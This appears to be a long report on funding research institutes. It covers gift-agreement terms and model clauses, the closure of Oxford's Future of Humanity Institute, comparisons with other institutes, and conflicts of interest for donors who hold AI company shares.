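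Because a donor's name can outlast everyone who agreed to it, a gift agreement can limit the name to a fixed period and state when the university may remove it sooner. Donors may pay less for a temporary name, but these terms can avoid a dispute like the one at Middlebury College in Vermont. The college renamed a chapel in 2021 because its donor, a former state governor who gave $75,000 in 1914, had supported eugenics. Opponents of the change sued in 2023, and the case reached the state's supreme court in March 2026.

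The agreement may also become public, so it is easier for everyone to plan from the start to publish it. Solicitors Journal's *Harrison v Information Commissioner* describes how a British tribunal rejected a college's argument for withholding its gift agreements. The college had already published the donor's name and the amounts, which the agreements allowed. At George Mason, according to the AAUP, the American professors' association, agreements began to surface in 2016, and campaigning by staff and students then pushed the university to review its gifts and write a new policy.

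### Payment in stages

Open Philanthropy promised FHI up to £13.3 million in 2018, with £6 million at the start. The Oxford Martin School described the rest as "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", whereas Open Philanthropy called it "conditional on successful hiring". An institute can use earmarked money for a new post, but it may not receive conditional money until someone has filled the post.

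The condition made practical sense because the full gift was worth more than four times FHI's previous annual spending in each of its three years. If the money had arrived all at once, much of it would have sat in an account. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had revised the amount five times, and it still held about £4 million that it could use elsewhere.

Conditional funding can also give a donor leverage. At the start, 55% of the money promised to FHI depended on "successful hiring", a phrase that neither public description defines. If it meant a number of signed contracts, Open Philanthropy had little discretion, but if it meant hiring people Open Philanthropy thought good enough, the donor had a say in appointments without a seat on any committee. Sandberg's view that the funding let FHI grow as its own staff wished suggests that the condition served mainly to avoid waste.

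The condition also allowed the host faculty to hold up the donor's payments by refusing to let FHI recruit, even if the institute and the donor agreed on everything. An agreement that ties money to hiring should therefore commit the university to approving posts within a set time.

Open Philanthropy used a simpler schedule for another Oxford research centre that year. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* records £2.4 million over five years in annual instalments, or about £480,000 a year. Fixed payment dates give the donor less room to judge the staff, provided that the donor must keep paying. If the donor may cancel the next instalment for any reason, the agreement is in effect a one-year gift that the donor can renew up to four times.

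A matching condition also protects an institute, because a donor who only matches other people's money can't provide more than half of the total. Cambridge and Rokos, for example, have discussed a further £60 million for a building if the university raises £60 million elsewhere. But an institute in an unfashionable field may struggle to raise the other half, and its researchers may spend a lot of time looking for it.

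### Reporting and renewal

After making its 2017 grant of £1.6 million to FHI, Open Philanthropy planned to ask six questions, including whom FHI had hired, what its most important research had been, whether the reserves had helped and whether it had won other grants. That is light reporting for a grant of this size, and none of the questions required FHI's research to reach a particular conclusion.

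Open Philanthropy also published its reservations. It thought that FHI's junior researchers had too little guidance, that much of the institute's best work depended on Bostrom, and that its technical knowledge of AI was limited. Published criticism from a major funder puts pressure on an institute, but outsiders can at least see it and judge whether it is fair.

Deciding whether to renew a gift gives a donor more leverage than requiring reports does. The 2018 gift covered FHI's programme for young researchers only until 2021. Open Philanthropy later added two grants totalling about £1.3 million for new scholars, and a committee reviewing the proposal set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Making a new decision each time lets a donor correct mistakes, but the institute has to keep persuading the donor. Early notice of the decision matters more to staff than a promise of renewal.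 If the donor must announce its decision 18 months before the money ends, a researcher on a two-year contract has time to find another job.

### Ending the agreement, and the donor's side

UnKoch My Campus' *Violations of Academic Freedom, Faculty Governance, and Academic Integrity* (2024) quotes David Koch, from a 2007 book, as saying that if recipients "start doing things we don't agree with, we withdraw funding". Any donor may decline to give again, but a right to stop paying partway through an agreement is more dangerous, because the institute has already hired people counting on the money.

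Donors have their own reasons to want such a right. In 2026 the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American non-profit that campaigns for donors' interests, reviewed ten years of court rulings and found that universities can often disregard a gift's purpose without legal consequences. In most states only the attorney general can sue over this. Moody reports that the son of a man who gave Ohio State University $30 million couldn't enforce the agreement because the estate had no standing to sue. Claudia Cummings of the Roundtable argues that small donors suffer most, since they have no lawyers and the attorneys general have other priorities.

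Philanthropy Roundtable wants new legislation, so it has an interest in the result, and the rulings it reviewed come from disputes that went badly enough to reach court. Doug White, a philanthropic adviser, still broadly agreed with the findings, but noted that whether a university has kept to an agreement is often a matter of interpretation. The law is changing slowly. The Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent* found that only Kansas and Iowa let donors sue. Its *Philanthropic Freedom* reports that Montana has since passed a law giving donors standing under written agreements. Similar bills in Florida, Oklahoma and South Carolina failed to become law in 2026, according to its *Protecting Donor Privacy and Donor Intent Across the Country* (2026).

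The only dependable remedy for a donor who can't sue is to withhold money not yet paid. Universities that resist any enforceable promise therefore encourage donors to stage payments and reserve broad rights of withdrawal, both of which threaten researchers. An agreement could instead let an independent arbitrator decide whether the university has misspent the gift and, if it has, let the donor recover what remains. The donor would then have less need to control the instalments.

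The university also needs the right to end the agreement, for instance if it learns something about the donor that would have led its committee to refuse the gift. It should be able to remove the donor's name and decline further payments while keeping the money it owes to staff. No such term will stop an insolvent donor's creditors from making their own claim on the money.

### Model clauses for an institute with one dominant donor

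The clauses below are the author's own, written for an institute that gets more than half its income from one donor. They don't come from any real agreement, and a lawyer would have to adapt them.

1. **Purpose.** The University will spend the gift on research into existential risk at the Institute. The Institute's researchers will choose the questions.
2. **Appointments.** The University alone will choose staff. The Donor may not nominate, interview or veto candidates. The University will decide on each request to fill a post within 60 days.
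3. **Publication.** Researchers may publish without showing the Donor their work first.
4. **Boards.** Neither the Donor nor anyone the Donor employs or nominates will sit on a body that decides the Institute's research, staff or budget.
5. **Name and disclosure.** The Institute will not bear the Donor's name. The University will publish this agreement, including the amount.
6. **Payment.** On signing, the Donor will pay a reserve equal to one year's planned spending, plus the first yearly instalment. The Donor may delay a later instalment until the Institute has spent the previous one, but for no other reason.
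7. **Reporting.** The Institute will publish a yearly account of its spending, posts and research.
8. **Renewal.** The Donor will announce at least 18 months before the last instalment runs out whether it will renew the gift.
9. **Ending by the Donor.** The Donor may stop paying and recover unspent money only if an independent arbitrator finds that the University has spent the gift outside its purpose and has not corrected this within 90 days.
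10. **Ending by the University.** The University may end the agreement if it learns facts about the Donor that would have led it to refuse the gift. It may keep enough to honour existing staff contracts.

Suppose the institute spends £2 million a year and the gift lasts five years. The donor would pay £4 million on signing and £2 million at the start of each of the next four years, £12 million in all. If an instalment did not arrive, the institute would still have enough money for a year, and it would never hold more than £4 million of the gift unspent.

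Clauses 6 and 9 restrict a donor the most, because they prevent it from leaving when its priorities change. A donor that won't accept them for five years might accept them for three. The shorter agreement would still be safer for researchers than a longer one that the donor could cancel at any time.

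## Housing an institute inside a university, and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A gift agreement can protect researchers from a donor, but they still need a university willing to employ them. By 2020 FHI had a sympathetic donor, funding with broad terms and more money than it could spend. The Faculty of Philosophy then stopped it from hiring, and within about three years it had shrunk from some 40 staff to a handful. Former members have published several accounts of what went wrong and disagree about who was to blame. Nobody from the faculty has given its side in public, so almost all the evidence comes from former staff who regretted the institute's closure.

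### How FHI outgrew the faculty

FHI began as four people sharing offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another small Oxford group. By 2019 it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visiting academics. Ough reports that it had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. According to the Oxford Martin School, the 2018 gift of up to £13.3 million was the largest in the faculty's history.

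FHI's hiring policy made extra work for its host. Sandberg explains that Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI took chances on unusual people by hiring them on two- or three-year contracts, and extended only about 30% of these. With 40 staff on these contracts, between 13 and 20 would have expired each year, and the faculty's administrators would have had to process the resulting renewals, departures and appointments.

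The best-known measure of the friction comes from a small grant to FHI. After the funder had awarded it and the university had approved it, one of the institute's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account in the faculty. The administrator later insisted that the number was literal. Staff jokingly called this amount of work "1 Oxford". At five minutes an email, it comes to about 26 hours, though one bad case is weak evidence about the average grant.

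Delays also prevented FHI from doing time-sensitive work. Early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a Covid-19 forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day at its height. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, in time to warn of a second wave, and had an offer of philanthropic money. But the plan required outside software engineers, and the university found it too difficult to accept the grant. Kulveit told Ough that universities don't process grants on the timescale of a crisis, and feared that the same would happen with other risks FHI studied.

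The faculty also had complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and travelled without filling in risk assessments. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine version of the same reporting, adds that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. (The magazine discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy.) These offences were minor, but dealing with them for 40 people may have been a burden on a small office.

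In a 2018 poem, Bostrom complained of a thousand meetings, emails and rules at Oxford, but added that within the inefficiency "there are spaces and hiding places" where odd projects could grow. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened that year, when the faculty got a new chair, who declined to be interviewed. In 2019 FHI's staff brainstormed what might destroy the institute. Many suggested some kind of administrative trouble, such as a hiring freeze. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

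### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

Ough dates the hiring ban to late 2020 and says it shocked FHI, even though it had been predicted. A ban on fundraising came with it. The faculty occasionally relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but never for long enough to let the institute recover.

An anonymous critic of Bostrom wrote in early 2023 that the faculty had meant the freeze to last until FHI sorted out its administrative problems. Nobody has published a more specific reason, and Oxford hasn't confirmed this one. A researcher who worked at FHI from October 2021 to January 2023 rejected some outsiders' assumption that the freeze was part of a general pause on hiring during the pandemic, pointing out that another institute in the same faculty was still recruiting.

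A hiring ban works like a slow closure when an institute's staff are on short contracts. If 40 people hold contracts of two or three years and the institute extends 30% of them each time they expire, 12 people remain after one round and about four after two. The Future of Humanity Institute's losses were less regular, because some people left early and one team left together. By June 2022, its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

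The ban also kept donor money from supporting the work it was meant for. In April 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant for FHI's programme for young researchers, although much of the 2018 gift stayed unspent. According to the researcher who arrived that October, the programme couldn't take on anyone new and largely came to a halt after its leader left. FHI was then about as well funded as it had ever been, and more donations could not have fixed the problem.

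FHI's operations staff tried to make up for the missing people. Bostrom says Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of those hours. The institute lost the ability to update its website that year.

The researcher who joined in October 2021 wrote that a handful of people still had great freedom to pursue their own work and that two senior researchers ran a popular seminar. But when the researcher's manager left, nobody took over the role, and the regular meetings where staff presented their work seemed to have stopped. In over a year, the researcher had one group call and one or two email exchanges with Bostrom, whose office was twenty feet away. The researcher conceded that readers might discount this account as the view of a disgruntled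 former employee.

### The appeal to the vice-chancellor and Cotton-Barratt's letter

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor for giving the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university disliked this. Nobody has published what the donor said, or whether the vice-chancellor replied.

The request was understandable, since FHI had few other influential allies at Oxford, but it was a serious misjudgement. Universities regularly assure critics that donors don't tell them how to run their affairs, and FHI was asking the source of the faculty's largest gift to go over the faculty's head. Giving way to a friendly donor on governance would make it harder for the university to refuse an unfriendly one, so the vice-chancellor had reason to resist even if FHI's complaint was fair. FHI could have asked senior academics from other departments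 to make the same case without creating that problem.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had set up the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, also sent to FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator with little inclination to communicate with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

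Someone other than Cotton-Barratt let the letter reach the faculty. The faculty now had a senior insider's written account of the failings it had presumably been complaining about, while FHI was trying to get the freeze lifted. Bostrom thought the letter well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and told Ough that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. He blamed a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had meant the letter to help FHI improve, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building it.

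### The 1996 email and the closure

In early 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of his ideas, had found an email that Bostrom sent to an online discussion group in 1996, when he was 23. In it Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and thought true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the statement. On 9 January he published the email himself, with an apology.

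In the new apology, Bostrom completely repudiated the "disgusting" email, which he said he had also apologised for within a day of sending it. He attributed some differences in people's cognitive abilities to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He wrote that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was not his area of expertise. Many readers, including some FHI staff, found the apology inadequate because it left that question open. Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. At least one FHI researcher resigned over Bostrom's conduct.

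Oxford condemned the views in the email, suspended Bostrom and opened an investigation. During the investigation he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. When staff asked about the institute's future, the university told them only that this was a matter for the director, whom they were not allowed to talk to. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work after about seven months away.

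Senior staff had been looking for a solution throughout these years. They considered keeping Bostrom as head of research and hiring a chief executive to manage the institute, moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. Staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, but Ough gives no evidence of this.

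In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the institute's remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, found out the following March, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him that the institute was closing and he had to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI for most of its existence, told colleagues at a pub gathering that the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to bring it about.

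### Bureaucracy as the cause

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg's history describes a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Every former staff member Ough interviewed thought the freezes were designed to throttle FHI's work. The emails, the lost forecasting project and the decision by FHI's largest team to give up its place at Oxford in 2021 support part of this account.

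Slow administration alone can't explain what happened, though. Oxford's rules apply to hundreds of research groups, and FHI had grown from four people to 40 under them. A hiring ban at a single institute is a deliberate decision. It may have been spiteful, as some staff believed, or overworked administrators may have been trying to avoid new commitments. The delays that preceded the ban are consistent with either motive.

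### FHI's own part in the breakdown

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration before leading CSER, thought the institute had brought much of the trouble on itself. After the closure he wrote, in a comment that Ough quotes, that during his time there FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought the biggest single cause of the closure was probably Bostrom's mismanagement of FHI's relationship with the university.

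Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that when he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted. He started meeting the administrator once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been skipping or inform someone it had left out. The administrator was soon working overtime to help with deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

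Ó hÉigeartaigh advised that an institute with unusual ideas should be easy to deal with in every other respect. He admired Bostrom's refusal to compromise on the research, but thought FHI had been just as stubborn about matters unrelated to its intellectual independence and had used up goodwill that it later needed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is good evidence for the early 2010s, when he tried cooperation and it worked. It is weaker evidence for the institute's last years because he had left by then, though he helped Oxford look for solutions as late as 2022. He accepted that relations might by then have become too bad for monthly meetings to repair. The administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, who had also spent difficult years between the two sides, would have divided the blame differently but thought Ó hÉigeartaigh's view deserved a serious hearing.

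Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong manager, at first dismissed Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, arguing that Bostrom had kept FHI intellectually independent for longer than anyone else in a similar position, and that this mattered more than smooth administration. After talking privately to others from FHI, he wrote that he had become more sympathetic to the view that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had harmed both sides. Sandberg, though critical of the faculty's bureaucracy, also faults FHI. He writes in his history that it did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with its host.

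### Reputation as the cause

The freeze began in 2020, about two years before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and before the email became public in January 2023. The faculty also formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was consulted about the institute's options before the email came to light, described relations as already highly dysfunctional. The trouble therefore did not begin with the email or with FHI's links to effective altruism after FTX's fall, though many people assumed in 2024 that Oxford had closed FHI for one of those reasons.

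The email could still have influenced the final decision, since the faculty chose not to renew the contracts a few months after Bostrom's return, when FHI had very few defenders left. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and that it had said no. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but it had just cleared him of racism and was very unlikely to tell him that it was closing his institute because of the accusation.

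The suspension probably did more damage than the publicity. For seven of FHI's last fifteen months, it removed the only person with whom the university would discuss the institute's future. A university that suspends a director should name an acting director, since the staff have done nothing wrong and may have contracts about to expire.

Oxford gave no public reason for closing FHI. According to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Ough sent the university detailed questions and got a general statement about regularly reviewing how best to organise research. Withholding the reasons may protect individuals, but it has left FHI's account almost unchallenged.

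### Size and academic standards

Bostrom says that Oxford privately told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This fits the situation in 2020 quite well, when a faculty built to teach philosophy was running an institute larger than itself, with constant turnover and staff that included biologists, computer scientists and lawyers. Niel Bowerman pointed out that the faculty and the institute also judged research by different standards. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for the institute.

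According to Bostrom, a philosophy faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy for 40 years and then looks for a replacement, whereas FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed. Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef full of crannies where colourful fish could hide, and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

Lack of capacity explains the 2024 closure much less well. By then FHI employed only a few people and can't have needed much managing. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI, with new staff and more classical philosophy. Whether or not that is right, the faculty evidently had room for a new unit and did not object to the broad subject.

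The most likely sequence is that FHI's growth overloaded the faculty and the institute's managers did too little to help. The freeze then removed the people and energy that might have repaired the relationship, until Oxford had very little to lose by closing what was left. The faculty's records might show something different, such as a dispute over money or an undisclosed complaint.

### The Global Priorities Institute

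The best comparison with FHI is the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which Oxford founded in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. Both institutes were in the Faculty of Philosophy. They shared an office building from 2021, had some of the same funders and worked on some of the same questions, including existential risk and digital minds. GPI kept hiring while FHI could not. In 2023 and 2024, people on all sides of the argument cited GPI as proof that an institute close to effective altruism could get along with the faculty.

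GPI was easier for a faculty to accommodate. It concentrated on philosophy, economics and psychology, and its researchers aimed to publish in peer-reviewed journals. It was also much cheaper to run, judging by its 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy, which was worth about a ninth as much per year as FHI's award. GPI's record therefore counts against the idea that the faculty was hostile to the whole field, but it doesn't show whether GPI was easier to accommodate because of better manners or because it was smaller and its work more conventional.

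The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) has since closed too, at the end of July 2025 according to its website. The site lists what GPI achieved in seven years, including 20 academic workshops, many journal papers and a training programme for economists whose graduates went on to universities such as Chicago and MIT. It gives no reason for the closure, and neither Oxford nor GPI's funders appear to have given one elsewhere. Ough's book and article both describe GPI as having survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but that description is now out of date.

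No reason was stated for GPI's closure, so it would be a mistake to assume that the faculty closed it too. Money may have run out, since the 2018 grant covered only five years. The founding director, Hilary Greaves, had also handed over to Eva Vivalt, an economist who explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that the post meant taking leave from the University of Toronto and returning in the autumn to teach. An institute whose director has a permanent job elsewhere may find it hard to persuade a university to plan for the long term.

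The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) outlived the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) by 15 months but lasted less than half as long. GPI's papers met the academic standards that FHI often ignored, but it still did not become permanent. An institute funded by gifts can satisfy its host university in every respect and still close when a grant ends or a director leaves. Only posts funded by the university remove that risk, and there is no sign that either institute had many.

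### Lessons from FHI's final report

Sandberg ends his history with advice for anyone who wants to found another FHI, including advice on dealing with the host university. He says that an institute inside a university has to maintain social relations with its neighbours, and that both sides need to see that their interests coincide. He says FHI made several serious mistakes in messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take them. He recommends finding friendly insiders who can translate between the two cultures, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh did with his monthly meetings.

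FHI also kept the informal habits of a four-person group for too long as it grew. It had few planning meetings and little hierarchy, and in Sandberg's opinion it "somewhat failed" to replace these habits with a proper structure. Cotton-Barratt's complaint about delegation suggests the same problem. Bostrom could keep four colleagues in touch with his thinking over lunch, but not 40, and he spent little time on the faculty because he was protecting his time to think.

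Sandberg also criticises the faculty's hiring criteria. He says FHI could hardly ever appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and that the insistence on a conventional academic record sometimes kept it from hiring people from under-represented groups. A host could deal with this by letting a panel from several faculties make appointments, though this would slow hiring.

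FHI's history shows the dangers of some of Sandberg's other recommendations. He favours short contracts because they let an institute take risks on people, but they also meant that a hiring ban could empty FHI in a few years. He praises the "protective bubble" that shielded researchers from paperwork, but other staff still had to do it, and the administrator with the 308 emails warned that colleagues had damaged their health, families and careers by doing so.

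The £13.3 million gift could have paid for better administration. If an experienced administrator costs £50,000 a year, 1% of the gift would have funded one in the faculty's own office for more than two and a half years. Donors tend to prefer paying for researchers, but a gift of that size should include a budget for the extra work it creates for the host. It should also set a deadline for approving posts, as the model clauses in the previous section propose.

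### A school that crosses faculties

An institute that draws on many disciplines might do better in a part of the university that belongs to none of them. Oxford already had such a place, the Martin School, which Sandberg credits with overcoming many of the barriers between faculties and colleges. The School funded FHI in its first years, but FHI stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy, which kept control of its appointments and accounts.

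Some of the School's other research moved to a new programme without leaving the university, which suggests what FHI missed. In 2011 the School began a programme on the effects of future technology, and FHI took part. Two of the programme's researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, found a new way to estimate which jobs machines might take over. Their estimate that 47% of jobs could be at risk was widely quoted. When this became a subject in its own right, the School gave it a separate programme, which later became the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work. Ord also went on to work on AI governance at the School, according to Ough's article.

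The disadvantage of a cross-faculty school is that it can cut a programme or disappear, whereas a faculty has students to teach and will exist for as long as the university does. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes 'utopian' Institute of Advanced Studies* reports that University College London decided to close an interdisciplinary institute that was about ten years old and had 12 research clusters, including centres for the study of racism and of collective violence. When the closure was announced, its deputy directors were still discussing with managers how the university would support research across disciplines. Institutes in a cross-faculty school also have to meet the school's own aims. The Martin School, for example, wanted to know how FHI's research would change the world.

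### Cambridge's arrangement for CSER

Cambridge gave CSER a board of senior academics from early on and now houses it in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. These arrangements have kept the centre close to the university. CSER has stayed open since FHI closed, and has received far less money from any one donor than FHI did.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has said that, as CSER's first executive director, he was too junior to have the kind of authority Bostrom had at Oxford. Most of the professors on the board did not work on existential risk and had quite different views from his, while the founder who agreed with him most chose to stay in the background. By 2015 he could see that he would have limited influence on the centre's direction, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

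He thought the resulting centre was probably better in some ways and worse in others than the one he would have built. Habryka was much harsher, claiming that CSER had given in to outside pressure and done less valuable work than FHI. He offered no examples, and Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected the charge. The quality of the two institutes' research is a matter of opinion, but their directors clearly had different degrees of control. CSER's director had to win over a board, while FHI's could follow his own judgement until he needed something from the faculty.

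A board also helps a university by bringing complaints into the open early. Senior academics on the board can explain the institute to their colleagues and tell the director when relations are going wrong. A board also makes it easier to replace a director or divide the job. Senior staff at FHI discussed splitting Bostrom's role for years, but there is no evidence that any body between him and the faculty had the authority to do it.

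### An outside charity that spends on the institute's behalf

An institute can stay in its university and have an outside charity handle some of the tasks that the university does slowly. One such charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, employs Russell's assistant at CHAI.

FHI had something similar, though it came late. OpenCharities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* shows that a charity of that name, which existed partly to support FHI, registered on 23 November 2020, around the time the freeze began. The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* records an income of £270,351 for the year to March 2022 and spending of £72,821, about 27% of that income. The researcher who worked at FHI for much of that year and the next never heard about the charity there. Its later reports to the regulator were long overdue.

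Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating costs, to be paid through another outside body, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity linked to effective altruism. This was several times what the Future of Humanity Foundation spent in its reported year.

This arrangement suits tasks that don't need a university post. A charity could have hired software engineers for Kulveit's forecasts within days, but it can't appoint anyone to an Oxford fellowship, supervise a doctoral student or renew a contract that a faculty wants to end. The arrangement would have eased FHI's daily work after 2020 but wouldn't have reversed the institute's decline.

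Running a charity alongside the institute also creates two classes of people in one office. At Trajan House, the building that FHI shared with GPI and several charities, university rules barred FHI's staff from a nap room that their neighbours could use. The division is more serious when someone has to establish who is responsible for an employee's safety, pay or harassment complaint. A faculty that already thinks an institute is trying to evade its rules may also see the charity as another attempt to do so. The university should therefore agree in writing to what the charity does, and the institute should publish the charity's spending beside its own.

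### Leaving the university

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at FHI in 2017 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, took the most drastic way out by leaving Oxford in 2021. Sandberg, a former colleague and so not a neutral source, says that it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration and that it has had great success since. By leaving, the team avoided FHI's closure.

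An independent body can choose its own staff and set their salaries. At Oxford, FHI had to fit everyone into the university's pay scales, including a Yale law graduate who started as an unpaid intern and then took a low-level administrative job. A spin-out's trustees can accept a grant in a week, but they also have to take over the university's work, including payroll, legal advice and checks on donors. The spin-out has no gift acceptance committee to question a generous offer from a dubious source, and no tenured colleagues to object if a donor starts to influence appointments.

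An institute that becomes independent also loses the use of its university's name. FHI's senior staff discussed leaving Oxford, as GovAI had, but were reluctant because they valued the connection. Oxford's name helped them get governments and other academics to listen to them on a subject that many people found strange. By 2021 AI governance was respectable enough for GovAI to manage without the name. A team working on a more obscure question, such as the moral status of digital minds, might have struggled.

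FHI lost its largest group, including some of the people who might have argued its case, just as the freeze was preventing it from replacing anyone. The others left too, some before the closure. Stuart Armstrong had already left and helped to start an AI safety company. Sandberg later joined a new research centre in Stockholm, and some of the others went to Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no link to the university. Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia".

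An institute will get better terms for leaving its host if it negotiates them before it needs to leave. The host, the institute and the main donor can settle at the start who would keep unspent money, the institute's name and its website, and whether doctoral students could finish under their existing supervisors. They can also agree that the host must give notice, perhaps a year, before it freezes hiring or ends the arrangement. With a year's notice in 2020, FHI could have moved as a whole, within Oxford or out of it, while it still had about 40 staff and millions of pounds to take with it.

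## Donors who hold stakes in AI companies

An institute with a supportive university and a well-drafted gift agreement can still depend on money that rises and falls with the companies it studies. This hardly mattered when FHI took its first gifts, because few donors owed their wealth to AI. It matters much more in 2026, because the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public and have promised a large part of their wealth to charity.

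### How the conflict works

Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives 5% of their value each year to research on the dangers of AI. One institute receives $5 million of that $50 million. It publishes a convincing report that the company's models are unsafe, and regulators respond with limits that reduce the company's value by a fifth. The donor's shares are now worth $800 million, and the yearly budget falls to $40 million. If the donor cuts every grant by the same percentage, the institute loses $1 million a year, enough to pay six or seven researchers at $150,000 each.

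The institute would lose the money even if the donor admired the report or had never read it. A donor who had sold the shares beforehand could have continued giving $50 million.

Most research has no visible effect on a company's value, and a researcher worried about next year's salary has more reason to think about the donor's opinion than about the share price. But if most of a field's funding comes from shares in one company, everyone in the field has a small reason to hope that the company does well.

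### What the donors own and have promised

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He told Politico that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work" and that both his investment and his grants were meant to improve safety as powerful AI came to market.

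Moskovitz's promise to put the profits from his Anthropic shares into grant-making is a good answer to anyone who suspects him of funding AI safety to enrich himself. But it doesn't solve the institute's problem and may make it worse, because a fall in Anthropic's value would now mean fewer grants. If he kept the profits, a fall would cost him money but might not affect his grants. He could break this link by selling the shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, but he would then give up whatever influence an early investor has over the company's approach to safety.

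Most of his fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models. Any Meta shares he still holds create the same conflict of interest, so a disclosure that mentioned only Anthropic would be incomplete.

A list of shareholdings would also omit personal ties. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once lived with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which it described as support for safety work and not an investment.

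All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Forbes had estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. That estimate didn't reflect talks that valued the company at $350 billion, nearly double its previous valuation. If the founders' wealth rose in proportion, the pledge would be worth about $40 billion. Other employees have promised to donate shares that could be worth billions, and the company has said it will match their donations.

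Donors may not pay what they pledge, however. Critics of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to give away most of their money, complain that most signatories haven't yet kept it.

### The projected $40 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose wealth comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and employees had together set aside about $370 billion for philanthropy. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, used Ransohoff's model in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that new giving could reach about $40 billion a year, which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

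Berger said the figure depends on both companies completing their share listings and the new donors spending 10% of their assets each year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* stresses that the figure is a modelled projection, not a commitment, and that Coefficient Giving stands to gain from it.

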